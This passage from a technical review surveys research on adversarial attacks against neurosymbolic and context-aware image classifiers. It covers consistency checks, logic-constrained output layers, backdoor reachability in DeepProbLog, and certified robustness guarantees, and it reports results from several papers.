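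None of those six detectors had a separate context check. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) added one that rejects a prediction if any two of its objects never appeared together in the training images. Their attacker gets a single attempt and no feedback. To get a pedestrian crossing labeled as a boat, the attack might also get a nearby stop sign labeled as water, since boats and stop signs rarely appear in the same picture.

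For each remaining object, the attack picks the easiest label to reach among those that occur with the target label, using a table of success rates measured beforehand on the attacker's own detector. With changes of up to 30 brightness levels, this plan fooled three unknown detectors and passed their checks on an average of 53.5% of images, against 28.8% for a plan with random labels. With a limit of 10 levels, the averages were 26.3% and 15.7%. Most of the benefit came from restricting the choice to labels that occur with the target label, since choosing among them at random still gave 51.7% at the larger limit.

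The printed procedure compares each new label only with the target label. It could therefore add two labels that each appear with "boat" but never with each other, and the check would reject the result. Comparing each new label with all the earlier ones would fix this.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker and the defender used the same record of which objects appear together, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. In the 2021 paper, the frequencies in PASCAL VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90 for the 20 classes they share, which is some reassurance. But a high correlation mostly reflects common pairs, such as a person with almost any other object. The check depends on the rarest pairs, where two datasets are most likely to differ.

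### Two networks that must agree

A defender can also compare two networks that do related tasks, without any record of normal scenes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) pairs an object detector with a segmentation network, which marks the outline of each object. The check counts how many objects both networks detect in the same place with the same label. The score is 1 if all the objects match and 0 if none do.

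They tested the check on 1,000 street scenes, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Attacks on one of the two networks often damaged the other as well, but in a different way, and the best pairs of networks detected the attacks with an AUC of 0.999. To simulate an adaptive attacker, they added a term to the attack that rewards similar outputs from the two networks. The next table shows the effect on one pair. Accuracy is mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors, on a scale from 0 to 100.

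| | Detector accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both, with the agreement term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack ruined both networks' accuracy but brought their agreement only about halfway back to normal. Even when the attack put nearly all the weight on agreement, the AUC was 0.95. This is a much better result for the defender than ADC's, though the two experiments used different networks, data and measures.

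A stronger version of the attack may also be possible. The attack combines its goals in a weighted sum, and Chen and colleagues note that its loss function could be improved. It also rewards any error, so the two networks can make different errors, and the agreement term then has to make their predictions match. An attacker could instead choose one list of false objects in advance, as Cai and colleagues do, and push both networks to predict it.

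## Classifiers that can only produce coherent outputs

The checks described so far inspect a prediction after the classifier has made it. A designer can instead build the rules into the classifier, so that no input can produce a contradictory set of labels. Takemura and colleagues mention one tool for this, PiShield, whose layers guarantee that the outputs satisfy given constraints whatever the input.

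### Building the rules into the output

A simple output layer can enforce a label hierarchy by replacing each broader label's score with the highest score among that label and all the labels below it. If the raw scores are 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "animal", the layer raises "animal" to 0.90. "Animal" can never score below "cat", so any threshold that switches "cat" on also switches "animal" on. The layer doesn't enforce exclusions, so "vehicle" could still be on.

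A semantic probabilistic layer can enforce any logical rules. It works with complete combinations of labels, sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

P(y | x, K) = P(y | x) · 1[y satisfies K] / Z.

Here x is the image, y a combination of labels and K the set of rules. The bracket is 1 if y satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z is the probabilistic score introduced earlier, the total probability of the permitted combinations before rescaling. The classifier predicts the most probable combination. The next table applies the formula to the earlier motorbike example, treating the raw outputs as independent probabilities:

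| Permitted combination | Clean motorbike | Careless "cat" | Coherent "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal alone | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cat and animal | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Vehicle alone | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Motorbike and vehicle | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The careless attack no longer makes the classifier predict "cat", but it still hides the motorbike, leaving "vehicle" as the only prediction. The coherent attack works as before.

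In a third design, the network predicts only attributes, and a fixed program or probability model derives the class from them. For ANIMALS, the network might predict "bird" and "good flier", and the program would conclude "albatross". An attacker can change the class only by changing the predicted attributes.

### What changes for the attacker and the defender

With labels that are simply on or off, the rule score is zero for every output of such a classifier, so it can't reveal an attack. (A score based on degrees of truth can still be positive, because uncertain outputs raise it too.)

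The attacker doesn't need to add a term for the rules to the attack's objective. An attack that raises the probability of "cat and animal" through a semantic probabilistic layer automatically favours a higher "animal" output and a lower "vehicle" output. The layer also helps the defender by strictly limiting what an attack can achieve, since no perturbation can make the classifier predict "cat" without "animal".

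A defender could still reject suspicious inputs by monitoring Z, which was 0.91 for the clean motorbike and 0.09 for the careless attack. But an attacker could evade this check too by adding a term that keeps Z high.

### Teso's question

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) finds that such rules don't generally protect a classifier, and that a rule can even spread the damage from one label to another.

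Teso's example has two images of handwritten digits between 1 and 4, with the rule that the digits add up to 5. The first image shows a 1, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "1" and 0.1 to "2". The second shows a 4 but is so unclear that each digit gets about 0.25, with "4" slightly ahead. The model predicts (1, 4) with a probability of 0.23 without the rule and 0.90 with it.

An attack on the first image then swaps its two probabilities. Without the rule, the model predicts (2, 4), which has one error. With the rule, (2, 4) is impossible, so the model predicts (2, 3) with probability 0.90. Both digits are now wrong, even though the rule is true and the attacker changed only the first image.

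The result depends on how clear the second image is. If the network gave "4" a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally, (1, 4) would have a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and (2, 3) a weight of 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.03. The rule would then undo the attack, as it would for any probability of "4" above 0.75. A rule thus favors the more confident prediction, and attacks readily produce confident errors.

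Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because an error in any network can spread through the rules. Knowing the rules may also help an attacker find a small perturbation that indirectly changes a chosen label.

### Reasoning from attributes to a class

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied the design that reasons from attributes. A neural network predicts attributes such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a model that can compute exact conditional probabilities efficiently, then relates the attributes to the class:

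P(class | image) = Σ P(attributes | image) · P(class | attributes),

where the sum runs over all combinations of attributes.

The image affects only the first factor. Chen and Zhao prove that if the attributes are independent given the image, an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than the sum of its changes to the individual attributes' probabilities. The circuit therefore can't amplify an attack. The damage can still be large, because completely changing one attribute may be enough to change the class.

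Their improved version, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. Suppose the only valid combinations of three digits are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). If an attack makes the network read (0, 0, 2), RNPC counts this towards the class of (0, 0, 0), which differs in only one digit. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the method can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 wrong ones, rounded down.

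Chen and Zhao tested this on four data sets, using only attribute combinations for which the classes differed in at least three to five attributes. On images of five handwritten digits, where d is 5, they attacked one digit at a time with an L∞ bound of 0.11. The original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Both exceeded 99% on clean images. RNPC's advantage tended to shrink once the attack targeted more attributes than the method can tolerate.

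Traffic signs were harder because the network had apparently learned to infer one attribute from another, such as white from a diamond shape, so an attack on one attribute also damaged predictions of the others. RNPC did no better than the original circuit on these images, and both lost their advantage over simpler models as the perturbations grew. Training on attacked images reduced the damage to other attributes and restored the advantage.

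These attacks raised the loss on the attributes, not on the final class. An attacker targeting the class could pick the closest wrong class and change just enough attributes to reach it, so the reported accuracies may be too high.

One ablation shows why stability alone is a poor measure of robustness. When Chen and Zhao let the method absorb all five digits, its accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack, because the prediction no longer depended on the image.

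### Neural and neurosymbolic models under the same attacks

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary networks with models written in Scallop, a language for logic programs that pass gradients back to a network. For each task, both models used the same type of network to process the input. The ordinary model learned the remaining steps from data, while the Scallop model used a handwritten program for them. The attacker had full access to both models, including the program.

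The table gives clean accuracy and the share of it lost under attack, both in percent. The ranges cover Scallop models that used different numbers of possible explanations for an answer. This number had no consistent effect on robustness.

| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: Scallop | Lost: neural | Lost: Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6–6.7 |
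| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3 | 96.3–96.8 | 99.1 | 10.4–11.3 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 |
| Leaf species | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 |
| Is there a path between two dots? | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 |

The program helped with arithmetic and counting. The counting task is the fairest evidence, because the ordinary network never properly learned to add five digits. The program made little difference on photographs, and the Scallop models were more vulnerable on the last three tasks. Attack strength varied between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

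In the path task, the network was supposed to report dots and connections, and the program to trace a path through them. When Richards and colleagues plotted these reports, they found that the network switched a single dot on or off to signal its answer, regardless of what the image showed. The program's rules still held, even though the symbols no longer had their intended meaning. Richards and colleagues link this shortcut to the model's vulnerability, although one task can't establish the cause.

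### Backdoors and reachable targets

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changes their labels. The trained model then works normally except on images that contain the trigger. A perturbation attack instead leaves the model unchanged and usually computes a new change for each image at test time.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs, and compared it with ordinary networks that used the same image encoder and training data. In most tasks, the model received an image and a context that the attacker couldn't change. For example, it had to multiply a handwritten digit (the image) by a known number from 0 to 9 (the context). The attacker altered 10% of the training examples, and the researchers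 repeated each experiment five times.

To explain the results, they define the reachability of a target output t as

R(t) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = t].

Here z is what the network recognises in the image, c is the context, and K(z, c) is the output that the rules derive from them. The probability is over the contexts in the test data. Reachability is therefore the largest share of inputs that a trigger can redirect to t if the network always recognises the same thing in the trigger.

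In the multiplication task, a trigger that the network classifies as 0 gives a product of 0 in every context, so the reachability of 0 is 100%. A trigger classified as 6 gives 24 only when the known number is 4, and no other digit gives 24 more often, so the reachability of 24 is about 10%. No two digits multiply to 13, so the reachability of 13 is 0%.

The next table compares reachability with the success rate of a patch trigger, in percent. In the clothing task, the item in the image must suit the same season as a known second item and cover a different part of the body. The driving task is to derive a car's actions from a street scene. It has no separate context, so each target is either fully reachable or impossible.

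| Task and target | Reachability | Success: ordinary network | Success: DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication: 24 | 10.2 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Addition: 9 | 10.5 | 99.8 | 9.8 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 60.5 | 99.4 | 58.8 |
| Driving: stop | 100 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Driving: forward and stop | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |

DeepProbLog blocked every target incompatible with the rules, but targets the rules allowed remained vulnerable, roughly in proportion to how reachable they were. The rules didn't prevent the network from learning the trigger. With only 1% of the training data altered, images with the trigger still formed a separate cluster in the network's internal representation.

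The rules usually gave much less protection when any wrong answer counted as a success. With the rules, the patch succeeded on 92.6% of inputs in the addition task and 95.7% in the driving task, compared with 98.4% and 94.6% for the ordinary network. In the multiplication task, however, a trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded on 83.3% of inputs for the ordinary network but only 0.6% for DeepProbLog.

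The low ceilings for addition and multiplication don't carry over to perturbation attacks. A backdoor is limited because the network reads the same trigger the same way in every context. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can choose the digit that suits the context. The relevant ceiling is then the share of contexts in which any digit would give the target. If all ten contexts are equally common, the ceilings are as follows:

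| Target | Fixed trigger (%) | New perturbation for each image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: 9 | 10 | 100 |
| Addition: 13 | 10 | 60 |
| Multiplication: 24 | 10 | 40 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0 | 0 |

Only the impossible target is equally safe from both attacks. The safety of the other targets also depends on whether a small perturbation can make the network predict the required digit, which reachability doesn't measure.

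### Combining several models through rules

Another approach uses rules to correct one model's predictions with the outputs of others. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a main network recognises traffic signs, and auxiliary models detect features such as shapes and contents. Detecting a feature that is sufficient for a sign counts in favour of that sign, while failing to detect a necessary feature, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign, counts against it.

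The pipeline, KEMLP, learns a weight for each model and adds up the evidence. If the main network (weight 2) detects a stop sign but the octagon detector (weight 3) finds no octagon, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the pipeline rejects the stop sign. Strong evidence can override the rules because their weights are finite, so unlike a semantic probabilistic layer, KEMLP doesn't guarantee coherence.

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 kinds of road sign. It raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5% against simulated stickers on stop signs. All the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only about 40 images. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 71.8% against L∞ perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels, and from 3.6% to 26.1% against perturbations of up to 32 levels. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.3%.

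The white-box attacker in these tests targeted only the main network, so the results don't show how KEMLP would perform against an attacker who targets all the models together.

The same gap affects the theory. Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of auxiliary models grows. In a simplified case with n models of each kind, accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − e)²),

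where a is the rate at which an auxiliary model correctly supports the right answer and e the rate at which it wrongly supports the other one. With ten models of each kind and a gap of 0.5 between the rates, the guarantee is 99.3%. With a gap of 0.2, it is only 55%. The proof assumes that the models make independent errors, given the true class and whether the input is under attack. A perturbation that misleads several models at once violates this assumption.

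### Certified guarantees

A certified guarantee covers every perturbation within a bound, including those that no tested attack has found. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) derives such guarantees for systems in which several networks feed a probabilistic model of the rules. Under the guarantee, an input change of size C or less cannot move the final probability by more than a given amount.

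The first step is to limit how far each network's output can move. One method, randomised smoothing, averages the output over copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ. If the average is g, any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most C leaves it between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second step finds how far the final probability can move when all the networks' outputs vary within their limits.

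A small example shows how a rule can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose that a photograph contains no animal, and that the smoothed outputs for "cat" and "animal" are both 0.10. With C/σ = 1.5, an attack could raise each to at most 0.586. The cat network alone has no guarantee, because its output could pass 0.5. If the system strictly enforces the rule that every cat is an animal, the final probability of a cat is

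cat × animal / (1 − cat × (1 − animal)).

This is only 0.45 even with both outputs at 0.586, so an attacker who targets both networks still cannot make the system report a cat.

The second step is hard in general. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the guarantee is at least as hard as computing the probabilities, which is #P-hard for many sets of rules. They therefore assume that the system can compute these probabilities exactly, as it can when the rules form a small or simply connected network. Their limits are exact for one family of tree-shaped models, but may be wider than necessary, though still valid, for more general rules.

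Yang and colleagues report certified robustness above 50% on photographs of primates with a label hierarchy, with half of the networks under attack and an L2 bound of 0.5. On a stock news task, they report certified robustness of almost 100% with all the networks under attack, but there the bound applied to the networks' confidence, not to changes in the text. The primate result assumes that the other half of the networks keep their original outputs, which is a strong assumption if all the networks receive the same altered photograph.
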